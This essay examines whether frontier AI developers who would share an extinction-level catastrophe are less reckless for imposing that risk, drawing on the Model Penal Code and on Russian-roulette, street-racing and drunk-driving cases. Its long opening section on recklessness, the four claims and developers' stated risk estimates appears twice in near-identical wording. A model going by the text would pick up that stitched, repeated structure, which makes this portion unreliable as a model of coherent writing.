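# Whether sharing a catastrophic risk makes imposing it on others less reckless

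## Why would dying in the same catastrophe make a developer less reckless?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Some of their leaders and researchers believe the technology could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. They mainly fear superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people at nearly everything and that its makers cannot control. Critics say it is reckless to keep building AI while believing this. One reply is that the builders would die along with everyone else, so they can hardly be acting with reckless disregard for other people's lives.

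That reply is the shared-risk argument. Its strong form is that someone who would suffer the same catastrophe as everyone else is not reckless toward them. Its weak form is only that such a person is less reckless than someone who imposed the same danger while safe from it. The term "frontier AI developer" covers both the companies and the people who direct or do their work, but the argument concerns the people, since only they can die.

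A commenter in an online exchange about AI companies argued that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, would have little motive to continue if they believed their work would kill them. Both have families, and even if they cared nothing for them, they presumably care about their own lives, and a fortune would be useless to them if they died. The commenter also asked whether all the staff, then almost two thousand people across the two companies, could be indifferent to their own survival. Later, the commenter compared the situation to a king who orders a new vaccine for all his subjects and takes the same dose himself. If his chemists have made a mistake, he dies too, and the commenter thought this shared risk was a better safeguard than any promise to debate the critics.

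The argument is appealing partly because it relies only on facts that anyone can see to support a conclusion about developers' state of mind. It is plausible that nobody would proceed while *expecting* to die, but a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten expects to live. Every developer could therefore satisfy the commenter's premise and still knowingly take a one-in-ten risk with everyone else's lives. Whether that would be reckless depends on what recklessness is.

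### What recklessness requires

The most careful definition of recklessness is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many American states have drawn on. Under section 2.02(2)(c), a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that his conduct will cause the harm in question. Given his purpose and what he knew, disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in his place. This definition is useful even without a criminal case against an AI company, because it breaks a loose term of abuse into parts that one can check.

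The word "consciously" requires awareness of the risk, which distinguishes recklessness from negligence, where a person fails to notice a risk he should have noticed. The Code has a separate category for people who act knowingly, meaning that they are practically certain of the result. A reckless person knows that the harm may happen but does not know that it will. (Several legal systems also recognise conditional intent, or *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a possible death and accepts it.) "Disregards" usually means going ahead in spite of the risk. It does not require coldness or contempt, so a man who dreads the harm he may cause but acts anyway has still disregarded the risk. The shared-risk argument is persuasive largely because people take "reckless disregard" to be the name of a feeling.

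The risk must also be substantial. The Code sets no figure, but it refers to the risk's "nature and degree", so the size of the possible loss counts as well as its likelihood. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average. A developer who sincerely thinks the probability is low may therefore still be aware of a substantial risk.

Recklessness under the Code requires an unjustifiable risk, because substantial risks are sometimes worth running. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a state provision on the same pattern, quotes the Code's Reporter, its chief drafter, on this point. His example is a surgeon, who may create a substantial risk without recklessness because the operation serves a proper purpose. That justification does not depend on whether the surgeon would die if the operation failed.

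Gross deviation is the least precise part of the definition, and the Hawaii commentary concedes that no one can say exactly which risks the law forbids people to ignore. The requirement is meant to keep small lapses out of the criminal law. It is especially hard to apply to AI because there is no settled practice for building something that might kill everyone. The Code's standard is the conduct of a law-abiding person, and a whole industry can fall short of it, so a developer does not meet it merely by doing what its rivals do.

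This list does not include the actor's own safety. Homicide concerns the death of *another* human being, so the fact that the defendant might also have died neither establishes nor negates an element of the offence. Self-endangerment (exposing oneself to the danger that one's act creates for others) can matter only indirectly, as evidence of what the person believed or of whether the risk was worth taking.

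### Wrong acts and blameworthy people

The definition also joins two judgements that moral philosophers usually keep apart, since "unjustifiable" applies to the act and "consciously" to the agent. Culpability is how much blame a person deserves for an act, as distinct from whether the act was permissible. A pharmacist who dispenses poison from a bottle that the manufacturer mislabelled has done something terrible, but if she had no way of knowing, she deserves no blame. A nephew who gives his aunt what he thinks is arsenic, but is actually the medicine she needed, has done her good and deserves a great deal of blame. The Code allows for this distinction by making a mistake about the facts a defence when it means that the person was not reckless.

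The shared-risk argument is mainly about whether developers are culpable. If it succeeded completely, it would show that they are sincere and bear nobody ill will, but it would leave open whether they may build frontier AI. Sincere people often do things that someone ought to stop them from doing. Likewise, showing that frontier AI development is permissible on balance would not clear a developer of blame if they believed it was indefensible and continued for the money.

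Blame also comes in degrees, which favours the weak form of the argument. The Code ranks acting purposely as most culpable, followed by acting knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Someone who shares a danger is plausibly less culpable than someone who watches from a bunker, but it is much less plausible that sharing the danger removes culpability entirely.

### Four claims in one

Part of the trouble in assessing the argument is that it makes several claims at once. Its defenders may mean any of these:

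1. The developer's own exposure is evidence that he thinks the risk small.
2. It gives him an incentive to take care.
3. It shows that he values other people's lives as much as his own.
4. It makes it fair to impose the risk on them.

A driver taking a full bus across an old bridge might be sure it will hold, having crossed it yesterday, and not think about the passengers at all. His presence on the bus is good evidence that he is confident, but it doesn't show whether he cares about anyone else. The danger doesn't make him careful either, because he doesn't believe in it, and the surer he is, the less reason he sees to check the supports.

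A different driver might think the bridge is rotten but cross it anyway because his employer has promised him a large bonus. He wants to live, so he inspects the planks and drives slowly in first gear. Sharing the risk makes him more careful, which benefits his passengers, but he still thinks the risk is large and would happily have sent them across without him.

A third driver cares about his passengers' lives as much as his own. He too thinks the bridge may well give way, but he crosses because he considers reaching the town on the far side worth the risk. He has not asked his passengers whether they agree.

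Fairness can also be present on its own. Suppose some travellers who dislike one another and know the odds agree to take turns driving. Today's driver is tired of life, takes no special care, and thinks crossing the bridge isn't worth the risk. Imposing that risk on the others may still be fair, but because of their agreement rather than because he is on board.

These claims also bear on different parts of recklessness. The developer's beliefs about the odds bear on awareness. An incentive to take care may reduce the actual danger, though someone with a reason to be careful may still be careless. Equal regard for others bears on culpability, and fairness bears on whether the risk is justifiable. Establishing one of these claims therefore does not establish the others. The online commenter began with belief (developers would not proceed if they expected to die) and ended with incentive (the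 king will check his vaccine), and hinted at fairness by saying that everyone gets the same dose.

### What developers say they know

Developers have said a good deal about the danger, so their willingness to share it is a less useful clue to what they think than it would be if they had kept silent.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety, and of "gambling with our lives". According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he said that many people at OpenAI have not fully grasped what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it well but race on because they believe someone less careful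 would otherwise get there first. In the Code's terms, he accuses Anthropic's people of recklessness and many of OpenAI's of something closer to negligence. If he is right, developers differ in how aware they are of the risk, and their awareness has to be established person by person.

In a reply that appears in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer said he was surprised that Coxon could be so certain "after six weeks on the job". But colleagues who had not resigned backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). In a post quoted by TechCentral.ie, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who also leads a research team there, wrote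 that more senior employees are generally more concerned. These posts are very direct evidence that developers are aware of the risk, because current employees wrote them under their own names about the product they are building.

Reports differ on what Amodei's own figure of 10–25% measures. The most recent, Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (26 October 2026), presents it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. NDTV reports it as the chance of things going "really, really badly", which could fall well short of extinction. The estimate is also older than these reports. His more recent remarks contain no number but point the same way: in September he told CNN that he agrees with Coxon more than he disagrees, according to Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* (2026). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the belief in inevitable doom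 false and self-fulfilling, and says he believes deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. This is consistent with his estimate, since someone who puts the odds of a good outcome at between three and nine to one would expect humanity to prevail while still seeing a substantial risk.

Anthropic also warns investors, in the prospectus for its stock-market flotation, that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus became public on 26 October, and Nolan notes that the company acknowledges in it that people inside the company share the concern. The warning may be boilerplate, because companies going public commonly disclose every risk they can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter observes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The filing is weaker evidence of what any individual believes than Hubinger's post, but it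 would make it hard for the company's leaders to say later that the possibility had not come up.

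## Why would dying in the same catastrophe make a developer less reckless?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems. Some of their leaders and researchers believe the technology could end in catastrophe, even human extinction. They mainly fear superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people at nearly everything and that its makers cannot control. Critics say it is reckless to keep building AI while believing this. One reply is that the builders would die along with everyone else, so they can hardly be acting with reckless disregard for other people's lives.

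That reply is the shared-risk argument. The strong form is that someone who would suffer the same catastrophe as everyone else is not reckless toward them. The weak form is only that such a person is less reckless than someone who imposed the same danger while safe from it. The term "frontier AI developer" covers both the companies and the people who direct or do their work, but the argument concerns the people, because a company cannot literally die in a catastrophe.

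A commenter in an online exchange about the AI companies clearly explained why sharing the risk would matter. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, have families. Even if they cared nothing for their families, they would presumably still care about themselves, and money would be useless to them once they were dead. They would therefore have little motive to continue if they believed their own work would kill them. The commenter also asked whether all the staff, then almost two thousand people across the two companies, could be indifferent to their own survival. A later comment compared the situation to a king who orders a new vaccine for all his subjects and takes the same dose himself. If his chemists have made a mistake, he dies too, and the commenter thought this was a better safeguard than any promise to debate the critics.

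The argument is appealing partly because nobody needs inside knowledge to make it. The commenter's premise, that nobody would proceed while expecting to die, is plausible, but it doesn't rule out proceeding at a substantial risk of death. A developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten still expects to live. Every developer could therefore satisfy the premise and still knowingly impose a one-in-ten risk on everyone else. Whether that would be reckless depends on what recklessness is.

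### What recklessness requires

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for criminal statutes and which many American states have drawn on, carefully defines recklessness. Under section 2.02(2)(c), a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that his conduct will cause the harm. Given his purpose and what he knew, disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would have acted in his place. The definition is useful even outside a criminal case against an AI company, because it breaks a loose insult into parts that we can check.

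The word "consciously" distinguishes recklessness from negligence, in which a person fails to notice a risk that he should have noticed. The Code also has a category for people who act knowingly, meaning that they are practically certain of the result. A reckless person knows that the harm may happen but is not practically certain that it will. (Several legal systems also recognise conditional intent, or *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a possible death and accepts it.) On the usual reading, "disregards" means going ahead in spite of the risk, and it does not require coldness or contempt. A man who dreads what he may be about to do, and does it anyway, has disregarded the risk in this sense. Much of the shared-risk argument's appeal comes from reading "reckless disregard" as the name of a feeling.

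The risk must also be substantial. The Code sets no figure, but it refers to the "nature and degree" of the risk, so the severity of the possible harm counts as well as its likelihood. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to eight million deaths, so a developer may sincerely think the probability low and still be aware of a substantial risk.

Recklessness also requires the risk to be unjustifiable, because substantial risks are sometimes worth running. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a state provision on the same pattern, quotes an example from the Code's Reporter, its chief drafter. A surgeon may create a substantial risk without recklessness because the operation serves a proper purpose. The example does not depend on whether the surgeon would die if the operation failed.

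Gross deviation is the least precise element of recklessness. According to the Hawaii commentary, no one can say exactly which risks the law forbids people to ignore. The requirement keeps small lapses out of the criminal law. It is even harder to apply to AI, because there is no settled practice for building something that might kill everyone. A developer may point out that its rivals are all doing the same, but the Code's standard is the conduct of a law-abiding person, which a whole industry can fail to meet.

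This list does not include the actor's own safety. In a homicide case the harm is the death of *another* human being, and the risk that the defendant would also die neither adds nor removes an element of the offence. Self-endangerment (exposing oneself to the danger one's act creates for others) can matter only indirectly, by helping to show what the person believed or whether the risk was worth taking.

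### Wrong acts and blameworthy people

The definition also combines two judgements that moral philosophers usually keep separate, since "unjustifiable" describes the act and "consciously" describes the agent. A pharmacist who dispenses poison from a bottle the manufacturer mislabelled has done something terrible, but she deserves no blame if she had no way of knowing. A nephew who gives his aunt what he thinks is arsenic deserves a great deal of blame, even if it turns out to be the medicine she needed and does her good. Culpability is how much blame a person deserves for an act, as distinct from whether the act was permissible. The Code recognises this distinction by allowing a mistake about the facts as a defence when it means the person was not reckless.

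The shared-risk argument bears mainly on culpability. If it succeeded completely, it would show that developers are sincere and bear nobody any ill will. It would still leave open whether they may build frontier AI, because sincere people often do things that others ought to stop. Likewise, showing that frontier AI development is on balance permissible would not clear a particular developer of blame if that developer believed it indefensible and carried on for the money.

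Blame also comes in degrees, which favours the weak form of the argument. The Code ranks acting purposely as most culpable, followed by acting knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Someone who shares a danger is plausibly less culpable than someone who watches from a bunker, but it is much less plausible that sharing the danger removes their culpability entirely.

### Four claims in one

Part of the trouble in assessing the argument is that several claims go under its name. Its defenders may mean any of these:

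1. The developer's own exposure is evidence that he thinks the risk small.
2. It gives him an incentive to take care.
3. It shows that he values other people's lives as much as his own.
4. It makes it fair to impose the risk on them.

A driver might take a full bus across an old bridge because he crossed it yesterday and is sure it will hold, without thinking about the passengers at all. His presence on the bus is good evidence that he is confident, but not that he cares about anyone's safety. The danger doesn't make him careful either, because he doesn't believe in it, and the surer he is, the less reason he sees to stop and check the supports.

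A different driver thinks the bridge is rotten, but his employer has promised him a large bonus for crossing it. He wants to live, so he inspects the planks and drives across slowly. His wish to survive makes the passengers safer, but he would happily have sent them across without him, even though he thinks the risk is large.

Or suppose the driver loves his passengers as much as himself. He too thinks the bridge may well collapse, and he crosses because reaching the town on the far side is worth the risk to him. He has given their lives the same weight as his own, but he hasn't asked whether they would take that risk to get there.

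Fairness can also be present without the other factors. Suppose a group of travellers dislike one another, all know the odds, and agree to take turns driving. Today's driver is tired of life, takes no special care, and thinks crossing the bridge isn't worth the risk. Imposing that risk on the others may still be fair, but because of their agreement rather than because he is on board.

These claims also bear on different parts of recklessness. The developer's beliefs about the odds bear on awareness of the risk. An incentive to take care may reduce the actual danger, though a developer with a reason to be careful may still be careless. Equal regard for others bears on culpability, and fairness bears on whether the risk is justifiable. A defender who establishes one of these claims must still argue for the others. The online commenter began with belief (they would not proceed if they expected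 to die) and ended with incentive (the king will check his vaccine). The detail that everyone gets the same dose also suggests fairness.

### What developers say they know

Developers have said a good deal about the danger, so their willingness to face it themselves is a less useful clue to what they think than it would be if they had kept silent.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety, and of "gambling with our lives". He said many people at OpenAI have not fully grasped what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it well but race on because they believe someone less careful would otherwise get there first, according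 to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. In the Code's terms, he accuses Anthropic's people of recklessness and many of OpenAI's of something nearer to negligence. If he is right, one has to establish awareness person by person, because developers differ in how well they understand the risk.

Some doubted Coxon's authority. The political scientist Ian Bremmer professed surprise that he could be so definite "after six weeks on the job" (Osterhout 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). But colleagues who had not resigned backed him. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) at Anthropic. In a post quoted by TechCentral.ie, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel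 Marks, who leads the company's work on overseeing advanced systems, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. These statements are about as direct as evidence of awareness gets, because current employees made them under their own names about the product they are building.

Reports differ on what Amodei's own figure of 10–25% measures. On 26 October 2026, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, presented it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. NDTV describes it as the chance of things going "really, really badly", which could fall well short of extinction. The estimate is also older than these reports. In September he told CNN that he agrees with Coxon more than he disagrees, according to Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* (2026). But Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, also calls the belief in inevitable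 doom false and self-fulfilling, and says he believes deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. These views are consistent, because a 10–25% risk is substantial but still leaves humanity more likely than not to avoid disaster.

Anthropic also warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its IPO prospectus, a legal document made public on 26 October. In it, as Nolan notes, the company acknowledges that people inside the organisation share the concern. A prospectus is an imperfect guide to belief because companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter observes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Hubinger's post is better evidence of what an individual thinks. Still, after this filing, the company's leaders could not easily claim that the possibility had never come up.

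Some former insiders give higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published on 3 October, Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, gave the same figure in November for a disastrous outcome if development continues at full speed, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. These estimates don't establish what present developers believe, but they come from people with similar training and a similar view of the field, who stated them publicly where present developers can hardly have missed them.

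Such percentages are surely unreliable, but a developer can be aware of a risk without estimating it accurately. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls the figures "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, offers 10–20% himself but told CNN in August that anyone who gives such a figure is making a wild guess, as Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Irving also disclaims any precision. Yet a driver who cannot say whether a bridge has a 2% or a 40% chance of collapsing still knows that he is taking a risk with his passengers. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, however, thinks doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, and a developer who sincerely thought the danger negligible would lack the awareness that recklessness requires, though he might still be negligent.

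Fortune and Prothom Alo both mention the suspicion that the warnings are advertising, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. If the speakers do not mean what they say, their warnings are not evidence that they are aware of the risk. Coxon denies that it is a stunt and says that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, though his word does not settle the matter for every speaker. Even if the suspicion is correct, it is an awkward defense of the developers' character, because it clears them of recklessness by implying that they are frauds.

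Developers mostly defend their work on other grounds. NDTV lists three reasons for continuing despite the danger: the benefits are worth the risk, nobody can learn to make such systems safe without building them, and if one company stops, another will get there anyway. These are justifications for taking an acknowledged risk, and none of them depends on the developer's own exposure to it. Hinton doubts the argument about competition. In Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, he asks whether one should join the most safety-minded company and hope that it wins, or try to slow everyone down, and he favours slowing down. Coxon calls Anthropic's version of the argument a "hubristic gamble" and says that anyone who means to rush alignment work should first be far more certain that no safer path exists.

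## How have common-law courts judged people who shared the danger they created?

The *Model Penal Code* leaves the actor's own safety out of its definition of recklessness, but judges might still have taken it into account in practice. Judges in common-law countries develop much of the law case by case, and they have had many chances to consider the question. People who race on public roads, drive drunk or play Russian roulette usually endanger themselves too, and some survive to stand trial. The charge is most often involuntary manslaughter, which roughly means killing someone unintentionally through reckless or unlawful conduct. Prosecutors must prove both that the defendant was reckless and that his conduct caused the death, so a defendant acquitted for lack of causation may still have been reckless.

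### Two games of Russian roulette

In *Commonwealth v. Atencio* (1963), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld a jury's manslaughter verdicts against two men who had played Russian roulette with a third, who died. On 22 October 1961, James Atencio and James Marshall spent the day drinking wine with Stewart Britch in his room in a Boston rooming house, and the talk turned to Russian roulette. Marshall saw that the revolver held one cartridge, spun the cylinder, put the gun to his head and pulled the trigger. Atencio did the same. The gun did not fire either time, and Atencio passed it to Britch, who shot himself dead.

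Each defendant had taken the same gamble as Britch with the same gun, so few defendants could show a more equal share in the danger. But their main argument was about causation. They said there had been three games of solitaire, and only Britch took part in the third. Chief Justice Wilkins replied that a jury could find "mutual encouragement in a joint enterprise". The survivors may have had no duty to stop Britch from playing, but they had a duty not to join him. On this reasoning, endangering themselves helped make them guilty, because by putting the gun to their own heads they had encouraged him to do the same.

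The defendants came closer to claiming that they had cared about Britch's safety when they asked for an instruction that the jury could find a defendant had not recklessly disregarded it if he had urged Britch not to pull the trigger. The appeal judges thought the trial judge had covered this by telling jurors that anyone who quit before the shot was not responsible. Quitting goes well beyond urging someone else to stop, and a defendant does neither by having already taken his own turn. Britch's willingness to play didn't excuse the survivors either. Wilkins assumed that it would have defeated a civil claim for damages, but he held that the state had its own interest in preventing the death.

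In *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld a second-degree murder conviction for a death in a game that endangered only the victim. James Malone, 17, suggested "Russian Poker" to his friend William Long, 13, who answered, "I don't care; go ahead." Players normally hold the gun to their own temples, but Malone held it against Long's side and pulled the trigger three times. The third pull fired the shot that killed Long. Malone testified that he had loaded the chamber next to the firing chamber and had not expected the gun to go off. Chief Justice Maxey put the chance of harm at sixty per cent or more, apparently because three pulls use up three of five chambers.

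That conviction required malice, but not ill will. The boys were on friendly terms, Malone apologised as Long jumped off his stool, and the jury accepted that he had not meant to kill Long. Maxey found malice because Malone had deliberately done something very dangerous and uncalled for, "in callous disregard of its likely harmful effects on others". A defendant's affection for the people he endangers was no defence, though the online commenter found such affection reassuring in Altman and Amodei.

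The two cases are poor evidence for the weak form of the shared-risk argument. The boy who took no risk was guilty of murder and the men who took one were guilty only of manslaughter, but the Boston defendants faced no murder charge, and Britch fired the fatal shot himself, whereas Malone fired the shot that killed Long. If Malone had first held the gun to his own side and pulled the trigger three times, then reset the cylinder and done the same to Long, Long would have been in exactly as much danger. Nothing in Maxey's reasoning suggests that the verdict would have been different.

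### When a racer dies

Atencio and Marshall also relied on two decisions that had cleared drag racers after a competitor's death. Wilkins answered that much in a race depends on the competitor's skill, while in roulette the bullet's position is a matter of luck. This difference matters for causation because a racer who crashes has often made a mistake of his own, which comes between the other driver's challenge and the death, whereas skill cannot affect the result once a roulette player has pulled the trigger.

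In *Commonwealth v. Root* (1961), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania threw out the manslaughter conviction of a man who had accepted another driver's challenge to race at night on a rural highway. They reached 70 to 90 miles an hour where the limit was 50. Near a bridge, where the road narrowed to two lanes, the other driver tried to overtake, swerved into the path of an oncoming truck and died. Chief Justice Jones thought Root's recklessness was "obviously present", but held that he had not caused the death directly enough, because nothing he did forced the other driver to swerve. Justice Bell agreed, though he called the racing outrageous. Justice Eagen dissented, reasoning that one should expect a driver in a race to try to overtake. In these opinions, none of the three justices counted the danger to Root himself in his favour.

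Jones contrasted Root's case with the Superior Court of Pennsylvania's *Commonwealth v. Levin* (1957), in which the victim was a passenger in the rival car. Levin had cut sharply in front of that car at about 90 miles an hour and forced it into a tree. The court upheld his conviction, although the maneuver must have put him in considerable danger too.

In *State v. McFadden* (1982), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld a street racer's manslaughter convictions for the deaths of the other racer and a bystander, even though his car was not in the collision. Michael McFadden and Matthew Sulgrove were racing in Des Moines when Sulgrove lost control at about 80 miles an hour, crossed the median and hit an oncoming car. The crash killed Sulgrove and Faith Ellis, a six-year-old passenger in the other car.

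McFadden did not dispute on appeal that the racing had been reckless. He argued that Sulgrove had accepted the risk of his own death, and that *Root* required a more direct cause. The Iowa judges rejected both arguments. They preferred the ordinary test of causation, which asks whether the result was foreseeable, and held that a victim's participation does not by itself prevent a conviction. They also noted that the statute punished causing the death of "another person". Sulgrove therefore could not have committed manslaughter against himself, and McFadden could not be guilty as his accomplice in that death, so the convictions had to rest on McFadden's own driving.

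Florida's judges took a different view of the victim's choice. In April 1988, Isaac Velazquez and Adalberto Alvarez agreed to race a quarter of a mile on a road that ended at a canal. They finished safely, but Alvarez then turned around and sped back toward the canal, and Velazquez followed. Alvarez reached an estimated 123 miles an hour and Velazquez an estimated 98. Both men braked too late and went through the guardrail, and Velazquez survived the crash that killed Alvarez.

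Velazquez pleaded no contest to vehicular homicide but kept his right to appeal. In *Velazquez v. State* (1990), the Florida District Court of Appeal reversed his conviction. The judges had "no trouble" finding that he had driven recklessly, since he had endangered everyone nearby. They cleared him because Alvarez, the other driver, had in effect killed himself by voluntarily racing, turning back and driving at 123 miles an hour. The judges added that if Alvarez had hit and killed an oncoming motorist who was using the road lawfully, Velazquez would have been guilty of that death.

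The motorist example is close to a controlled experiment. Velazquez's speed, beliefs and danger to himself are the same in both versions, but he is innocent if a fellow racer dies and guilty if a stranger does. His own exposure can't explain the difference because it is present in both versions, so he is innocent in the first because the victim had joined the race.

An Oregon case supports the same conclusion. Daniel Warren was a passenger in a racing car and died after its driver ran a stop sign into the path of a truck. In *State v. Petersen* (1974), the Court of Appeals of Oregon upheld the surviving racer's manslaughter conviction. The majority called it "an immaterial matter of chance" that the victim was a participant's passenger and not an outsider. Chief Judge Schwab dissented. He observed that people often join together in reckless conduct, and saw no point in convicting the survivors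 if everyone had done so "knowingly and voluntarily", a passage the Florida District Court of Appeal later quoted with approval. He added that it would seem strange to prosecute professional racing drivers whenever one of them died on the track. The majority replied that track racing poses very little risk to the public, unlike a race past houses, a school and a playground. Later that year, the Oregon Supreme Court sided with Schwab in the same case.

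The judges disagreed about the result, but neither side gave the defendant credit for having been in one of the cars. The majority considered a racer equally reckless whoever dies, while Schwab thought it should make a difference if the victim willingly took part.

Schwab's exception covered Warren, who had been with his driver at the service station where they arranged the race. But riding in a car does not automatically make someone a racer. The Iowa Code's *Drag racing prohibited* (2011), for instance, does not count a passenger as aiding or abetting a race. The test on Schwab's approach is whether the passenger knowingly took part, and someone who accepted a lift home and then found himself in a race would have a strong claim that he did not.

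Courts have disagreed much less when the victim was a bystander. The Oregon appeal judges traced the rule back to an English case of 1846, *Regina v. Swindall*, in which two men were racing horse-drawn carts, one of them ran someone over, and both were guilty. In Iowa's *State v. Youngblut* (1965), the other racer hit a car and killed a woman riding in it. The court held that the defendant could face a manslaughter charge even though his own car had missed hers. Pennsylvania may be an exception. Eagen thought that Root would have gone free under the majority's test even if the truck driver had died. If so, he would have gone free because of a strict rule about causation, whether or not he had been in danger himself.

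Velazquez's defence may also be weakening in Florida. The state's judges followed his case in *Smith v. State* (2004), upholding the dismissal of a vehicular homicide charge. But Pumphrey Law Firm's *Major FL Court Expands Vehicular Homicide Liability in Street Racing Cases* describes a later prosecution in which a jury convicted a racer named Desange, who then argued that the dead man had consented to race. The article's title suggests that this argument failed.

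### The unwilling passenger

In each of these races, the driver and the dead racer had both taken part and had both been in danger, so it is easy to confuse the two facts. In a police chase, a passenger can be in danger without having chosen to take part. Suppose a driver is giving a hitchhiker a lift when a police car signals for him to stop. He accelerates instead, the hitchhiker begs him to pull over, and a minute later they hit a wall and the hitchhiker dies. The driver was in the same danger, but hardly anyone would think that this shows proper regard for the hitchhiker.

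If an accomplice from the same burglary were in the passenger seat, shouting at the driver to go faster, the driver would be in no more danger than before, but he would seem less to blame for the accomplice's death than for the hitchhiker's. A court that followed Schwab might clear him of manslaughter in the accomplice's death, and one that followed *McFadden* might well convict him. The hitchhiker's death would be easier to prosecute in either court.

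In the closest real example, a California court convicted Vondetrick Carr of second-degree murder in 2004 even though he had shared the danger he created. According to a California Courts opinion on his later attempt to overturn the conviction, Carr drove drunk with four children in his car and ran three red lights. At the third, he hit a pickup truck at 70 miles an hour, and one of the children died.

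California allows a murder conviction for an unintended death if the killer acted with implied malice. Other states use the term "extreme indifference to human life." The leading decision on drivers is the California Supreme Court's *People v. Watson* (1981). Robert Watson drank large quantities of beer in a bar, drove through a red light and avoided another car only by skidding to a halt in the intersection. He then sped away and, at another intersection, hit a car at about 70 miles an hour in a 35-mile-an-hour zone, killing the driver and her six-year-old daughter. The lower courts refused to let the murder charges go to trial, but the Supreme Court reinstated them.

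Justice Richardson wrote for the majority that implied malice, unlike gross negligence, requires that the defendant himself appreciated the risk. He must have known that he was endangering "the life of another" and have acted with conscious disregard for life. Richardson thought the drinking, the speed and the near miss could support that finding, though he stressed that prosecutors would still have to prove it at trial. He also cited *People v. Fuller*, in which burglars fleeing the police at high speed nearly hit one car head-on and then killed the driver of another. The appeal court there had said the burglars could face a second-degree murder charge for their driving alone. Chief Justice Bird dissented in *Watson*, warning that almost anyone who drove home from a social occasion after a few drinks and had a fatal accident could now face a murder charge.

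Watson could easily have died in the collision himself, but Richardson did not discuss this among the arguments he answered, and the majority gave it no weight. Their silence is weaker evidence than a rejection would have been, because judges mostly respond to the arguments lawyers make. (German judges did have to address the point after a fatal street race in Berlin.) Even so, nearly every drunk driver could say that he had risked his own life. In *People v. Whitfield*, another California case, a jury convicted a drunk driver of second-degree murder after a witness described his head nodding shortly before the crash, as if he were fighting off sleep. If a driver's own danger were a good answer to a murder charge, one would expect defence lawyers to have relied on it heavily.

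The majority's treatment of Watson's braking is even more awkward for the shared-risk argument. Watson presumably braked because he did not want to crash, and Richardson took the skid marks as a sign that he understood the danger. Trying to avoid a disaster can therefore help prove the awareness that recklessness requires. Safety research at an AI company is likewise evidence that its staff know about the danger, although they deserve much more credit for it than Watson does for braking if they start early enough for it to work.

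### Player, passenger or bystander?

The people who would die in an AI catastrophe have very different relationships with the companies. Rival developers compete voluntarily, and many of them know the danger. If one company's system killed the staff of another, the judges in *Velazquez* might well say that the dead had been racing too. Some employees have doubts about the race but stay in their jobs. Their position is roughly that of Daniel Warren, who rode as a passenger knowing what the driver planned to do.

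Most people have not joined the race in any such way. Many use AI products, and their money may help keep the companies going, but Schwab's exception was for someone who knowingly takes part in the reckless conduct itself. A neighbour who paid Velazquez to deliver parcels would have helped keep his car on the road without becoming a drag racer. Many other people have never paid for an AI product or have never heard of the companies, and a large number are small children.

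They are bystanders, then, but unusually helpless ones. Someone who knows that people race on a certain road can often take a different one, whereas there is nowhere to go to avoid human extinction. In that respect the public is more like the hitchhiker, who can't get out of the car, and whose driver can truthfully tell him that they will both die if it crashes. Some of the public may also want to reach the place where the developers say they are going, which gives them a passenger's interest in the journey. For the courts this would make little difference, since neither a bystander nor an unwilling passenger has agreed to take part. (Whether agreement has the same importance in morality is a larger question.)

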